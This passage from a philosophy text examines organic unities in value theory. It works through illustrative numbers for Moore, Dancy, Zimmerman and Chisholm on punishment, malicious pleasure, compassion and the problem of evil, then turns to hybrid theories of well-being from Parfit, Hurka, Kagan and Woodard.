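Brown also compares the two accounts in a simple formal model. Let *v*(*x*) be the value of *x* taken by itself, and let *v*(*x* in *W*) be its value considered as a part of *W*. In the torturer's case, *W* consists of his wickedness *w* and his happiness *h*. Two conditions then give the result he calls atomism:

- Additivism: a whole is worth the sum of the values its parts have in it, so *v*(*W*) = *v*(*w* in *W*) + *v*(*h* in *W*).
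- Invariabilism: a part has the same value in every whole, so *v*(*w* in *W*) = *v*(*w*) and *v*(*h* in *W*) = *v*(*h*).
- Atomism: a whole is therefore worth the sum of the values its parts have by themselves, so *v*(*W*) = *v*(*w*) + *v*(*h*) = −8 + 5 = −3.

Brown considers atomism absurd, and anyone who agrees must give up additivism, as Moore does, or invariabilism, as Dancy does. A hedonist can keep both because he accepts −3. Fletcher (2010), in *Brown and Moore's Value Invariabilism vs Dancy's Variabilism*, adds that Dancy also rejects additivism, since he thinks a part may contribute less value to a whole than it has in that whole. But Brown and Dancy disagree only about whether the value of a part can vary.

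Brown sides with Moore partly because he thinks variable values are redundant. We already know that wickedness alone is worth −8, happiness alone +5, and the two together −13, which is enough to rank all three states of affairs. Adding that happiness is worth −5 as a part of *W* does not help us compare anything.

Fletcher replies that Moore's account needs just as many evaluations. In his example, A takes pleasure in believing that B admires him. The pleasure seems better if B does admire A than if B is indifferent to him or loathes him. Fletcher values the pleasure alone at +5 and gives illustrative values for B's attitudes and for the wholes, from which one can calculate what each account requires.

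| B's attitude to A | Value of the attitude alone | Value of the whole | Holistic account: value of the combination | Conditional account: value of the pleasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Admiration | +5 | +20 | +10 | +15 |
| Indifference | 0 | +3 | −2 | +3 |
| Loathing | −5 | −10 | −10 | −5 |

Dancy needs a different value for the pleasure in each row. Moore keeps the pleasure at +5, but he has to treat pleasure with admiration, pleasure with indifference and pleasure with loathing as three distinct things, each with its own value. Fletcher concludes that neither view is favoured by simplicity.

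His conclusion is correct if only the pleasure changes its value. Each account then needs seven figures: four for the pleasure and the attitudes alone, and three for the combinations or for the pleasure in context. But the conditional account also allows B's attitude to change its value inside the whole, which would add three more figures that the values of the wholes do not determine. In the bottom row, for example, the pleasure could be worth −5 and the loathing −5, or the pleasure +2 and the loathing −12. So Brown's complaint about redundancy has some force unless Dancy can say which part changes, and by how much.

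Fletcher also objects that Moore's account distorts the judgements it is supposed to explain. When we learn that a man who went to prison was innocent, we seem to change our minds about the same punishment, rather than turn to a different thing with a different value. Fletcher therefore thinks that the conditional account may be superior and that the case for Moore is at least unproven. But the change of mind is compatible with both accounts. Someone who calls the punishment bad after learning that the man was innocent may mean the pain, or he may mean the punishing of this man for this crime, and Moore can say that the latter was bad all along.

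### Where the +5 comes from

Both accounts start from the value of happiness by itself, which Moore would find with his isolation test. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the test is less informative on Dancy's view, because a thing that is good in isolation may not be good elsewhere. Zimmerman agrees with Noah Lemos that the test is impossible as Moore describes it, since no state can exist without the person who is in it. They suggest considering the state while ignoring everything related to it. For happiness, this means considering only that someone is happy and leaving open what sort of person it is.

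One might doubt that a state described in so little detail has any value. Heathwood mentions this option for pleasure. The simple state of being pleased may be too indefinite to be good or bad, so that only more detailed states, such as being pleased by a particular fact, have value. Similarly, a kind person's happiness could be worth +5 and a torturer's −5, while happiness as such had no value. Then no value would change between contexts, and no combination would have to add anything. But we could no longer say that happiness is good and then make exceptions. We would have to evaluate every sufficiently detailed kind of happiness separately.

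### Losing the good will

Suppose a kind and happy person has a good will worth 8 and happiness worth 5, for a total of 13. If she loses the good will and nothing bad replaces it, the amount of value lost depends on what happiness is worth in someone whose will is neither good nor bad.

| Judgement about happiness without a good will | Holistic account | Conditional account | Value left | Share lost |
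|---|---|---|---|---|
| It is worth as much as before | Happiness is worth 5, and the combination adds nothing | Happiness is worth 5 in both cases | 5 | 62% |
| It is worth nothing | Happiness is worth 0, and its combination with a good will adds 5 | Happiness is worth 5 with a good will and 0 without | 0 | 100% |

The share of value lost differs between the rows, but within each row it is the same on every account. The conditional account therefore does nothing to establish the judgement in the bottom row, and anyone who thinks that losing the good will destroys all the value has to defend that judgement in some other way. A contented baby is a reason to doubt it, because babies do not yet have a good will in Kant's sense and few people think that their happiness is worthless. Kant's claim that a good will is an indispensable condition of deserving happiness may still seem to favour the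 judgement. But the torturer's happiness may be worthless because he is cruel, in which case the mere absence of a good will is not enough to cancel the value of happiness.

If cruelty does replace the good will, the total falls from 13 to −13 on both accounts. On the holistic account, the remaining happiness is as good as before but is now part of something terrible, whereas on the conditional account it is no longer good.

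The difference matters when we imagine a future that lacks one element but has all the others in full. On the holistic account, if people are as happy as before, their happiness is worth just as much, and any loss beyond the missing element is in the value of the combination. On the conditional account, people could be exactly as happy as before and their happiness could be worth nothing, so "in full" can describe only the amount of happiness.

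## Malicious pleasure, punishment and compassion: wholes with good and bad parts

The torturer's happiness seems to improve nothing, even though happiness is a good. But an evil can seem to make things better, and Moore thinks this happens when a wicked person suffers punishment. He also thinks that a good response to something bad, such as pity for a person in pain, can be among the most admirable things there are. He discusses both cases near the end of *The Ideal*, where he explains most carefully what he means by the value of a combination.

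### Two evils that are better together

Suppose a person's wickedness has a value of −10 and the pain of his punishment −4, each considered by itself. The sum is −14. If combining them adds 11, the total is −3, which is less bad than either the wickedness or the pain alone. In Moore's terms, the punished wickedness has a value of +11 as a whole and −3 on the whole.

People who call punishment good may mean that the pain suits the crime, which is a claim about the +11, or that a world with the crime and its punishment is better than a world with neither, which is a claim about the total. Moore accepts something like the first claim and sees no reason to believe the second. The table shows how much the total depends on the value given to the combination.

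| Value of the combination | Total | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | −11 | Punishment makes things worse |
| +6 | −8 | Punishment improves on wickedness alone |
| +11 | −3 | The whole is less bad than either evil alone |
| +15 | +1 | The whole is good |

Moore says that the whole may be less evil than either part alone, which here requires a combination worth more than 10. He infers that it may be worth creating an evil for its own sake when another evil already exists. This requires a combination worth only more than 4, because punishing someone who is already wicked then improves matters, even if the punishment deters and reforms nobody. But nobody should welcome a crime for the sake of punishing it, since having neither evil, which is worth 0, is still better.

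The pain can also be too intense to improve the whole, as Moore accepts. If it were worth −20 and the combination still +11, the total would be −19, much worse than the −10 without punishment.

Moore finds the same distinction in art. He thinks that classical works aim at the greatest value as a whole, while romantic works sacrifice some of this to make one part as good as possible. A temple might have parts worth 6 and an arrangement worth 10. An opera might have parts worth 14, thanks to one great aria, and an arrangement worth 2. Both would be worth 16 in total, so neither style is necessarily superior.

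He has no argument for the +11 beyond the judgement itself. Someone who thinks that only good effects can justify punishment will value the combination at 0, which makes the total −14. The judgement is easier to share when the pain is remorse. According to Floyd (2019), in *Organic Unities: A Response to the Problem of Evil*, Chisholm credited Brentano with a "law of retribution", which holds that evil accompanied by the sorrow of punishment or remorse is better than evil without it. Few people would want a dying murderer to feel cheerful about his crime, even if his feelings could no longer affect anyone. But remorse is the murderer's own response to what he did, and the pain of a prison sentence need not be. One can think that a bad act calls for remorse without thinking that it calls for any other pain.

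### Pity for King Lear

Moore calls something a mixed good if it is good on the whole but has something evil or ugly as an essential element. Compassion is one of his main examples. It includes an awareness of someone's pain and an aversion to that pain, and both also occur in states of mind that Moore considers great evils. A cruel person is aware of the same pain but enjoys it, and a spiteful person feels the same kind of aversion towards something good. Moore judges that the awareness and the aversion are admirable together. He argues that the value does not come from the emotion alone, since he finds nothing to admire in someone full of pity for an admirable person's happiness.

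He analyses conscience in a similar way. In his view, strong feelings about doing right get almost all their value from a vague awareness of the evils that wrong actions usually involve, together with hatred of those evils. He thinks that contemplating mere rightness could not have great value.

Moore's view implies that the world would lose admirable things if nobody could think of anything evil. But the evil need not exist, since an audience can pity King Lear although no such king ever suffered. Suppose pity for imagined suffering is worth +5 and real suffering is worth −10. Moore thinks that compassion for real suffering is somewhat better as a whole than compassion for imagined suffering, so suppose also that the reality of the suffering adds +2.

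| Situation | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| No suffering, real or imagined | 0 | 0 |
| Pity for an imagined king | 5 | +5 |
| Real suffering that nobody pities | −10 | −10 |
| Real suffering that someone pities | −10 + 5 + 2 | −3 |

When suffering already exists, pity improves things by 7, apart from any help it leads to. But it would be better still to have the play without real suffering, so Moore includes tragedy in the Ideal and leaves out every actual evil. He thinks pity is worth less when it rests on a false belief that the suffering is real, so the audience should also know that it is watching a play.

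This conclusion requires a real evil to outweigh the good of any response to it. Moore says only that there is no reason to doubt this. One reason for doubt is that many people can respond to the same evil. If ten thousand people each feel pity worth +0.01 for a prisoner whose suffering is worth −10, their pity adds up to +100, and the world is better because he suffers. Most people would reject that result. Moore could reject it too, since he denies that values must add up, but he would have to hold that an evil outweighs all the responses to it combined. The principle of organic unities does not imply this.

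### Outweighing and defeat

*Schadenfreude*, or pleasure in another person's pain, combines a good and an evil. If Mary's pain is worth −10 and John's pleasure in it +5, the sum is −5. So, as Heathwood points out, anyone who simply adds these values must say that once Mary is suffering, John's enjoyment of it makes things better.

*Evil Pleasure* compares two worlds that exclude the harm cruel people usually cause. In both, a superhero inflicts only as much suffering on evildoers as he must, and he achieves the same good results. The only difference is that in one he enjoys the suffering. Someone who ranks worlds by total well-being, and counts this pleasure as part of the superhero's well-being, has to prefer the world where he enjoys it. Those who prefer the other world cannot be objecting to the consequences.

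Chisholm's distinction between outweighing and defeat offers an explanation. If a good dinner is worth +5 and the restaurant's noise −3, the food outweighs the noise and the whole is worth their sum, +2. Silence would raise it to +5. When a whole defeats the goodness of one of its parts, weighing the good parts against the bad can't account for the whole's value. Chisholm and Noah Lemos, another defender of organic unities, note that John's state of mind is just as malicious if he only believes that Mary is in pain. In that case there is no pain to outweigh his pleasure.

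Zimmerman assigns numbers to this view to examine it. John's being pleased at Mary's pain is worth −10, his simply being pleased is worth +5, and every other part of the state is worth 0. The combination must then be worth −15. Brentano seems to have held a similar view, although he also endorsed a principle of summation. He condemned malicious pleasure but held that pleasure as such is good, which is why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chisholm counted him as a believer in organic unities.

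One could try to avoid the −15 by finding an overlooked bad part. The imagined pain might count as part of John's state because his pleasure is about it, or the bad part might be his having an inappropriate emotion. Zimmerman thinks these suggestions deserve further investigation, but his own case against the principle does not depend on them.

### A state too thin to have a value

Zimmerman agrees that John's malicious pleasure is bad but denies that it has a good part. He thinks the bare state of being pleased is too indefinite to have any value, and he calls such a state evaluatively inadequate. Unlike a neutral state, which falls between good and bad, an inadequate state has no place on the scale of value.

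Zimmerman's *Evaluatively Incomplete States of Affairs* (1983) had already illustrated this with a simple form of hedonism on which the value of a pleasure is its intensity multiplied by its duration. A pleasure of intensity 10 is worth 50 if its duration is 5, and 200 if its duration is 20. If we know only that Smith is feeling a pleasure of intensity 10, the theory gives no value, not even 0. Knowledge may be similar. Perhaps it is good to know that promises ought to be kept, but not that Elm Street runs into Oak Street. If so, the bare fact that Smith knows something has no definite value.

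In the case of malicious pleasure, the missing detail is what John is pleased about. Without that detail, being pleased has no value, so there is no goodness in his being pleased for the whole to defeat.

Like anyone who adds values, Zimmerman has to avoid counting the same value twice. Suppose that John is pleased at Mary's pain while sitting and smoking a cigar. This larger state is plausibly also worth −10. But it contains his being pleased at Mary's pain, worth −10, and his being pleased at it while sitting, also worth −10, so adding these would give −20. Zimmerman therefore counts only basic value. A state has basic value if it has final value and none of its smaller parts does. Only John's being pleased at Mary's pain meets this condition, so the sum is −10, which is also the value of the whole.

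He prefers this account mainly because of a link between value and attitudes that Chisholm and Lemos also accept. If something is good, it is fitting to favour it for its own sake when one considers it as such. But Zimmerman sees nothing to celebrate when someone gloats over another's pain. On Chisholm's account, we should welcome John's being pleased and deplore his being pleased at Mary's pain, a divided response that critics have called "evaluative schizophrenia". The division does not arise if being pleased has no value. A similar appeal to feelings supported Moore in the case of deserved pain, where sorrow mixed with satisfaction seemed right.

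In *Basic Final Value and Zimmerman's The Nature of Intrinsic Value*, Perrine argues that Zimmerman's definition of basic value leads to a contradiction if we accept one plausible assumption about value, and proposes a different definition. Perrine also notes that Moore has reason to separate basic from non-basic value, because deciding which parts to count does not settle how their values combine. So even a sound definition of basic value would not refute Moore. The argument against him depends on the claim that being pleased has no value.

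### Lemos's objections and the problem of compassion

One objection to this claim is that defeat is a familiar idea outside ethics. If a ball looks red to you, you have a reason to believe that it is red. If you then learn that you have an eye disorder that makes green things look red, that reason seems to stop supporting the belief at all, rather than merely being outweighed. Perhaps malice defeats the goodness of pleasure in the same way.

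Zimmerman replies that the ball's appearance *would* give you a reason if you did not have the disorder. By analogy, John's pleasure would be good if it were not malicious. This does not imply that the pleasure is good as things are, which is the only claim he finds odd. He concedes a lot here, because C. D. Broad and Hurka both define organic unities by the values that the parts would have apart from the whole, and Moore's isolation test also concerns what a thing would be worth alone. On Broad and Hurka's definition, Zimmerman's reply is not an objection to the principle.

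Zimmerman tries to close the gap by distinguishing being pleased from being *just* pleased. When someone is just pleased, the pleasure neither suits its object nor clashes with it, and questions of desert do not arise. Being just pleased may well be good, but John's pleasure is inappropriate, so being just pleased is not part of his malicious pleasure and its value does not count toward the sum. Lemos objects that Zimmerman breaks the rules of isolation when he points out that being pleased can occur in both innocent and malicious pleasures. Zimmerman uses the same distinction to reply that he mentions these contexts only to make clear which state he means.

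The distinction works if the parts are states of a person, described more or less fully. But a defender of Moore could say that the part is the pleasant sensation, which may be exactly alike in John and in someone enjoying a joke. That sensation alone may be worth +5. So whether malicious pleasure is an organic unity depends partly on how we divide it into parts, and Zimmerman admits that his view of parts is open to dispute.

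Lemos also objects that being pleased is surely preferable to being pained, so both must have some value. Zimmerman answers that we prefer being pleased for the sake of the more specific states in which it might occur, just as we can prefer a ticket in a lottery with better prizes before knowing what the ticket has won. His answer is convincing because the preference can reverse once we know the details. If two people hear about Mary's pain, it seems better to be the one it distresses than the one it delights.

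Precise numbers raise another difficulty, because John may have only a vague idea of how much pain Mary is in, so his pleasure may not have an exact value such as −10. Zimmerman suggests adding ranges instead. A state worth between −12 and −8 and another worth between −3 and −1 would together be worth between −15 and −9. Lemos doubts that ranges can represent vague values accurately. If they cannot, Zimmerman claims only that the value of a whole is always proportionate to the basic values of its parts. He offers this as a rough approximation, and it is hard to test unless he says which relations count as proportionate. If multiplying the values of the parts counted, for example, Moore would be right that we cannot simply add them.

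Compassion is the most serious problem for Zimmerman. Jane is pained at Mary's pain, and it seems fitting both to approve of her response and to regret that she is in pain. Zimmerman once held that compassion, like malicious pleasure, has no valuable parts, but he now thinks that was a mistake. He grants for the sake of argument that Jane's pain, which has a definite intensity and duration, is bad and that her compassion is good, though he doubts the second claim. If the pain is worth −5 and the compassion +3, he needs another part worth +8, and he suggests that it is Jane's experiencing an appropriate emotion.

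By his own standard, however, that state looks too indefinite to be worth 8, or anything else. "Jane is experiencing an appropriate emotion" leaves open what the emotion is about, how strong it is and how long it lasts. It would be equally true if she felt mild irritation at a late train. With those details added, the state would be very close to the whole of her compassion, and its value would be hard to distinguish from what Moore calls the value of the combination. Denying that compassion is good does not remove the difficulty. If it were worth −1, it would still be less bad than the bare pain, as Zimmerman grants, and something would have to account for the difference of 4.

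Zimmerman says he has no argument that the values are proportionate in this case, but knows of no good reason to deny it. The indefiniteness of his extra part is a good reason to deny it. His argument is stronger against malicious pleasure, where he needs no extra part. He claims to have shown only that Moore was wrong to call the existence of organic unities certain, not that there are none. He also doubts that the dispute matters much, since both sides usually make the same judgements about the wholes.

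### Defeated evils and the problem of evil

Zimmerman mentions one exception, the argument that this is the best of all possible worlds despite the evil in it. Philosophers of religion have long asked why an all-powerful and perfectly good God would allow evil. God would not need evil as a means, since he could produce any effect directly. But as Heathwood explains, if the principle of organic unities is true, an evil might be necessary to a whole as one of its parts, and even an all-powerful being cannot create a whole without its parts.

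Chisholm thought a theist should say that God defeats evils rather than merely outweighing them. If God merely outweighed an evil worth −3 with a good worth +5, he could have made a better world by leaving out the evil. If the evil is defeated, leaving it out may not improve the world. Pruss (2008), in *Defeating evil*, proposes that people defeat an evil done to them when they forgive it. He thinks we can sometimes see this directly and infer that a greater good has come from the evil.

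Forgiveness suits the theist better than compassion does, because forgiveness requires a real injury, whereas an audience can pity an imaginary king. But Pruss needs a betrayal together with its forgiveness to be at least as good as no betrayal. If the betrayal is worth −10 and the whole is worth −2, forgiveness is very valuable but the betrayal is still regrettable. People who forgive a betrayal usually still wish it had not happened, which suggests that a negative value for the whole is more natural. This is not decisive, since they may be thinking of their own good and not the world's.

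Moore had already considered this use of his principle in *The Ideal*. He grants that such arguments are valid in principle, because an evil could be necessary to the greatest good as a part of it. But he thinks we have no reason to believe this of any actual evil, however small.

Floyd argues that the principle helps the theist more than Moore allows. J. L. Mackie had claimed that God's existence is logically incompatible with the existence of evil. Floyd replies that a good God can coexist with anything good, and that some good wholes, such as acts of courage and mercy, contain evils. He concludes that God can coexist with the evils in these wholes. But a good whole may still be worse than one God could have created without the evil. To justify the evil, the theist has to claim that no whole without it would have been as good.

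William Rowe's argument concerns evils that seem to serve no purpose, such as the suffering of a fawn in a forest fire. Floyd answers that, since the value of a whole does not depend only on the values of its parts, we cannot infer from the fawn's suffering that the whole containing it is bad. That is correct, but the theist cannot infer that the whole is good either. Someone who denies that a whole's value is the sum of the values of its parts can still judge the whole directly, as Moore does with punishment, and many people do not see the fawn's death as a good whole.

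Floyd also says that no evil is pointless, because the larger whole to which it belongs could not exist without it. But any whole depends on its parts in this way. A misprint is essential to the exact text in which it occurs, yet correcting it is still an improvement. Rowe asks whether preventing the fawn's suffering would have meant losing some greater good.

The dispute about malicious pleasure has since become part of the debate about the problem of evil. In *Organic Unities, Summation, and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Lemos defends the principle of organic unities against the charges that it is incoherent, that it leads to evaluative schizophrenia and that the usual examples do not support it. In *Organic Unities and the Problem of Evil* (2019), Zimmerman replies that Lemos may not have answered the objection from evaluative inadequacy, and that if so, the problem of evil may be harder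 than some theists have suggested. Even if Lemos is right, the theist still faces Moore's objection, because Moore accepted the principle but found no actual evil that it justified.

### Removing one part

The figures for punishment and malicious pleasure show what can happen when a part is missing.

| Whole | Part removed | Value before | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punished wickedness | The pain | −3 | −10 |
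| Punished wickedness | The wickedness | −3 | −4 |
| Punished wickedness | Both | −3 | 0 |
| John's pleasure at Mary's pain | The pleasure | −10 | 0 |

Removing John's pleasure improves things by 10, even if we count pleasure by itself as worth +5. Zimmerman would agree about the improvement, since he also values the malicious pleasure at −10. So a person can hold that a whole would be better without something usually good, while leaving open whether organic unities exist.

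In punishment, taking away the pain makes things worse, and so does taking away the wickedness, because then an innocent person is in pain. Someone who tested the parts one at a time would conclude that both should be kept, although it would be better to have neither. We could make the same mistake when judging possible futures. If a future becomes worse when we remove one element and keep the rest, that element may be valuable in itself, or it may only make up for something bad that remains. Courage in the face of real danger might be an example. A future would be worse if its people kept the danger and lost the courage, but that does not show that a future with neither would be missing anything.

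## Pleasure without knowledge and knowledge without pleasure: goods that need each other

Pleasure and knowledge seem worth having in any life, whereas courage may be worth having only where there is danger. It is less clear how much pleasure and knowledge are worth without each other. One person might spend fifty years in bliss and understand nothing, while another understands a great deal and does not care about any of it. Derek Parfit suggested that neither life might be worth much to the person living it, but that a life combining the pleasure with the understanding could be very good.

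In *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) asks what makes a life good for the person who lives it, which philosophers call well-being. Hedonists say it is happiness, and desire theorists say it is getting what one wants. Objective list theorists think certain things, such as knowledge, rational activity and the awareness of true beauty, are good for people whether or not they want them.

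Some hedonists reject the list with an argument like Sidgwick's. They say that knowledge would be worthless if the person who had it neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue, so all the value lies in the enjoyment and the desire. Parfit replies, much as Moore does, that this reasoning would also work in reverse. Someone who sees no value in the pleasure of counting blades of grass could conclude that pleasure is worthless and that all the value lies in the things on the list. Parfit suggests that each side may have mistaken a necessary condition for a sufficient one. Perhaps what is good for people is to have knowledge, rational activity, love and the awareness of beauty while strongly wanting them, and either half alone has "little or no value". He mentions this as a theory that might combine what is most plausible in the others, but does not commit himself to it.

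Wolf (2007), in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, describes a similar combination, but her subject is meaning, which she distinguishes from both happiness and morality. She writes that "meaning arises when subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness". Smoking pot all day does not make a person's life meaningful, however much she loves it, because the activity is not worth loving. Nor does worthwhile work that bores her. Wolf adds that a person must actively create, protect, promote or honour something valuable, not just admire it from a distance. Since meaning is only one of the things that make a life good, a life without it can still be good in other ways. If a cellist's life is worth 10 and meaning accounts for 4 points, ceasing to care about music would lower that value by at most 40 per cent, provided that her happiness and everything else stayed the same.

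According to Woodard's *Hybrid Theories*, Shelly Kagan explores the view that a person is well off if and only if her life contains objective goods and she enjoys having them. Kagan also distinguishes how well off a person is from how good her life is. A scholar who stops enjoying her knowledge may therefore lose all of her well-being but a much smaller share of the goodness of her life, which may still be fairly good.

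### Radical and moderate theories

Philosophers call such views hybrid theories. Hurka (2019), in *On ‘Hybrid’ Theories of Personal Good*, calls a hybrid theory radical if neither half has value alone, and moderate if the halves have some value alone and more together. He also separates symmetrical theories, which treat the halves alike, from asymmetrical ones, where one half has some value alone and the other has none. In the table below, knowledge and the enjoyment of it are always worth 10 together.

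| Theory | Knowledge alone | Pleasure alone | Share lost without the pleasure | Share lost without the knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radical | 0 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| Moderate and symmetrical | 2 | 2 | 80% | 80% |
| Asymmetrical, favouring knowledge | 4 | 0 | 60% | 100% |
| Asymmetrical, favouring pleasure | 0 | 4 | 100% | 60% |
| Plain sum | 5 | 5 | 50% | 50% |

Parfit's "little or no value" could describe either of the top two rows. Hurka counts Wolf as a moderate because she thinks subjective attraction and objective worth each have some value without the other. Kagan at times suggests the view in the fourth row, which also fits Mill's comparison of poetry and pushpin.

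Only the losses of 100 per cent follow from the theories themselves. A moderate theorist who valued each half at 4 would put the loss at 60 per cent. But we can still tell from the two losses whether the combination adds anything. If they sum to more than 100 per cent, the excess is the combination's share of the total value. That share is 60 per cent in each of the three rows above the plain sum and 100 per cent in the top row.

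### Which pleasure?

In the table, pleasure is one ingredient that can accompany knowledge or be missing. Hurka thinks hybrid theories go wrong by treating it this way. Suppose you eat chocolate while reading a poem, and enjoy the chocolate but not the poem. You have a pleasure and an objective good at the same time, but nobody who finds special value in enjoying poetry would find it here. For that, you have to take pleasure in the reading itself. The reading also has to merit the pleasure, because someone who delights in counting blades of grass does not create anything of special value by doing so. Hurka calls a pleasure fitting when its object merits it.

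If he is right, Parfit was wrong to suppose that the hedonists saw half of the truth. They valued pleasures for what makes them pleasures, and the chocolate provides that just as well as the poem does.

Fittingness is also an objective property. If you enjoy a good poem, your enjoyment suits the poem whether or not you are pleased to be the sort of person who enjoys poetry. Hurka thinks that fitting attitudes are virtuous, and virtue often appears on lists of objective goods. Kagan himself calls pleasure in an objective good a form of virtue. So a theory that seems to combine something subjective with something objective may combine two objective things, an activity and a fitting response to it.

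Hurka considers painful responses to find out whether the pleasantness of a response matters. A man may be ashamed of his malicious desire, and his shame fits the malice just as enjoyment fits a poem. If the malice and the shame together have some extra value (though perhaps not enough to make up for the malice), then a response only has to be fitting to create that value, even if it is painful.

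A hybrid theorist could insist that only pleasant responses count, but she would then need two organic unities, one inside the other, because fittingness and pleasantness would have to combine into the right kind of attitude before that attitude could combine with its object. Hurka sees no reason to accept this, because he thinks two things can be worth more together only if they stand in some significant relation, and the pleasantness of enjoyment does not relate it to a poem any more closely than the painfulness of shame relates it to malice.

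Pleasure might still be good in its own right. Hooker (2015), in *The Elements of Well-Being*, imagines Ajay, who pursues worthwhile goals as successfully as before but now also savours a drink each night before bed. Ajay seems slightly better off, which a radical theory cannot allow if the drink is not an objective good. Hurka points out that moderate theories have the same difficulty, since pleasure in a drink is not the kind that forms part of the valuable combination. Their defenders can add pleasure as such to the theory as a separate good.

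According to Woodard, Kagan also suggests that every sensory pleasure might be an enjoyment of the goodness of one's own body, so that Ajay is enjoying an objective good after all. This reply would not cover the pleasure of counting grains of sand, so someone who thinks the counter is better off for enjoying himself still has a reason to reject the radical theory.

### What each half is worth alone

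Hurka argues that a fitting pleasure may be worth more on its own than the pleasure of eating chocolate, and that excellent activities may be worth a good deal even when nobody enjoys them. If both claims are true, less of the value of an enjoyed excellent activity comes from the combination of pleasure and activity.

Hurka borrows an example from Alexander Sarch of a person who cannot feel pleasure or pain because of a genetic fluke, but who achieves many remarkable things. Her life seems better than one spent joylessly watching paint dry. Since a life without pleasure or pain is hard to imagine, Hurka adds a more realistic case, in which Tiger Woods plays golf only for the money. This Woods enjoys many things, including walking down the fairways in the sunshine, but not golf itself, and he would count blades of grass instead if it paid better. A radical theory implies that his life is no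 better than one spent counting grass for the same money and with the same pleasures. Hurka thinks it is considerably better, though it would be better still if Woods loved the game.

Kagan could agree, because he can say that the golf improves Woods's life without making Woods better off. Woodard notes that critics may insist their judgement is about well-being. Whether the example counts against a radical theory of well-being therefore depends on whether people can reliably tell judgements about how well off a person is from judgements about how good his life is.

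Hooker's example of a woman who resents a relationship for years, then finally sees that it was one of the most significant things in her life, bears more directly on well-being. She might think she had been better off all along than she realised. A hybrid theorist could answer that the relationship became good for her when she came to value it. Robert Adams, whose theory resembles Kagan's, allows something like this when he says that a swimmer who suffers while crossing the English Channel can enjoy the achievement afterwards. But Hooker thinks the relationship would have benefited the woman even if she had died without changing her mind. This version of the case separates the two views, but fewer people will accept Hooker's judgment about it, since the relationship would then have brought her only distress.

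Hurka assesses the value of pleasure without knowledge by considering Aristotle, whose beliefs about motion were largely false. Aristotle may have taken great pleasure in what he thought was knowledge. His pleasure was as fitting as it would have been if he had really had that knowledge, and Hurka thinks it was significantly good.

Aristotle is not an ideal example, however, because his pleasure may partly have been pleasure in a real good. His physics was impressive reasoning even where it was wrong, and rational activity is on Parfit's list. A clearer example is a man who memorises a hoaxer's pamphlet and delights in his supposed grasp of physics. His delight seems worth much less than Aristotle's, and a radical theorist could reasonably say that it is worth nothing. The pleasure we take in a friend's imagined good fortune supports Hurka better, because it shows concern for the friend even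 if we are mistaken.

If knowledge and the enjoyment of it are each valuable alone, adding their values may be enough to explain why having both is much better than having either. Suppose knowledge is worth 5, a fitting attitude to it 4, and the pleasantness of that attitude 1. Someone who has the knowledge but does not care about it has 5 points out of 10, and so does someone who enjoys knowledge he only imagines he has. Both are much worse off than someone who enjoys real knowledge, as hybrid theorists say, but the combination adds no value beyond that of its parts.

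Hurka asks how we could tell that more than this is missing. The two losses would have to add up to more than 100 per cent, and few people's judgements about such lives are precise enough to distinguish a loss of 50 per cent from one of 60. He therefore turns to a two-person case. If your friend's happiness pleases you, her happiness and your pleasure are both good, but he doubts that the truth of your belief that she is happy adds any further value. He then asks why there should be extra value when you are pleased by a state of your own. He grants that others may treat personal good differently and that some hybrid theory may be true, but he claims that the usual examples support it less than its defenders think.

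### Dependence without necessity

A defender of hybrid theories can accept that each half has value alone. Woodard thinks the central idea of these theories is that the contribution of one factor depends on the amount of another, and that joint necessity is only an extreme form of this. In his example, enjoyment contributes something even when its object is worthless, but contributes more as the object gets better. Likewise, the object's goodness contributes something even without enjoyment, but contributes more as enjoyment increases. A simple formula for this is *W* = *E* + *G* + *EG*, where *W* is well-being, *E* the amount of enjoyment and *G* the goodness of what one enjoys.

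If *E* and *G* are both 1, well-being is 3, and it falls to 1 if either is lost, a drop of 67 per cent. If both are 3, well-being falls from 15 to 3, a drop of 80 per cent. So the same theory can imply a larger loss in an excellent life than in an ordinary one. The amount of value that depends on the combination varies with how much of each good there is.

Even if both factors are necessary, that does not determine how to trade one off against the other. Woodard discusses an example of Heathwood's in which you want to treat a friend who would be ecstatic at a Madonna concert and would only mildly enjoy Miles Davis, whose music is supposed to be worthier of enjoyment. Suppose the friend's enjoyment is 9 for Madonna and 3 for Davis, and the worth of the music is 2 and 8. Multiplying enjoyment by worth gives 18 for Madonna and 24 for Davis, which implies that you would benefit your friend more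 by sending her to hear Davis. Heathwood finds this wrong. But if the theory squares the enjoyment before multiplying, Madonna scores 162 and Davis 72. Under both rules, a concert has no value for the friend if either her enjoyment or the music's worth is zero, but the rules disagree about which concert is better for her.

### Giving more weight to whatever is scarce

Hybrid theories appeal to people because a simple list of goods seems too permissive. If pleasure and knowledge each count separately, enough mindless pleasure could apparently make a life ideal. Hurka describes an alternative, which he calls a balancing view. The goods remain separate, but the less knowledge a life contains compared with pleasure, the more additional knowledge is worth compared with additional pleasure.

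One simple version takes the square root of the amount of each good and adds the results. A life with 100 units of pleasure and 100 of knowledge is then worth 10 + 10 = 20. Without the knowledge, it is worth 10. The first unit of knowledge would then add 1 point, about twenty times as much as another unit of pleasure. Making up for the missing knowledge with pleasure alone would take 300 more units. Hurka accepts that an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, make a life ideal, but for most people the best available life would contain both goods.

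The balancing view also explains why Sarch's joyless achiever seems so badly off. Her life has plenty of achievement but no pleasure, so even a little pleasure would add more than any one of her achievements. This explanation doesn't require the combination of pleasure and achievement to have a value of its own, since each term in the square-root version depends on only one good.

Losing all of one good is nevertheless worse than losing the same total from several. If the life with 100 units of each good loses 50 of each, it is still worth about 14, but if it loses all 100 units of knowledge, it is worth 10. Hooker uses a similar idea to decide which goods belong on the list as separate items. He concludes that friendship is a good of its own and not just a kind of achievement, even though keeping a difficult friend for decades is an achievement. His reason is that someone with many achievements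 and no friends would benefit hugely from one friendship, and much less from one more achievement of another sort.

We cannot infer how much is lost without a good from the fact that its weight rises as it becomes scarce. Suppose we multiply the two square roots instead of adding them. Knowledge is again worth more, compared with pleasure, when there is less of it, but the value of the life now falls from 100 to 0 when all the knowledge disappears. Hurka's view differs because he allows that pleasure could make up for the absence of knowledge. Someone who thinks nothing could make up for it needs a further argument.

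### One necessary condition or many

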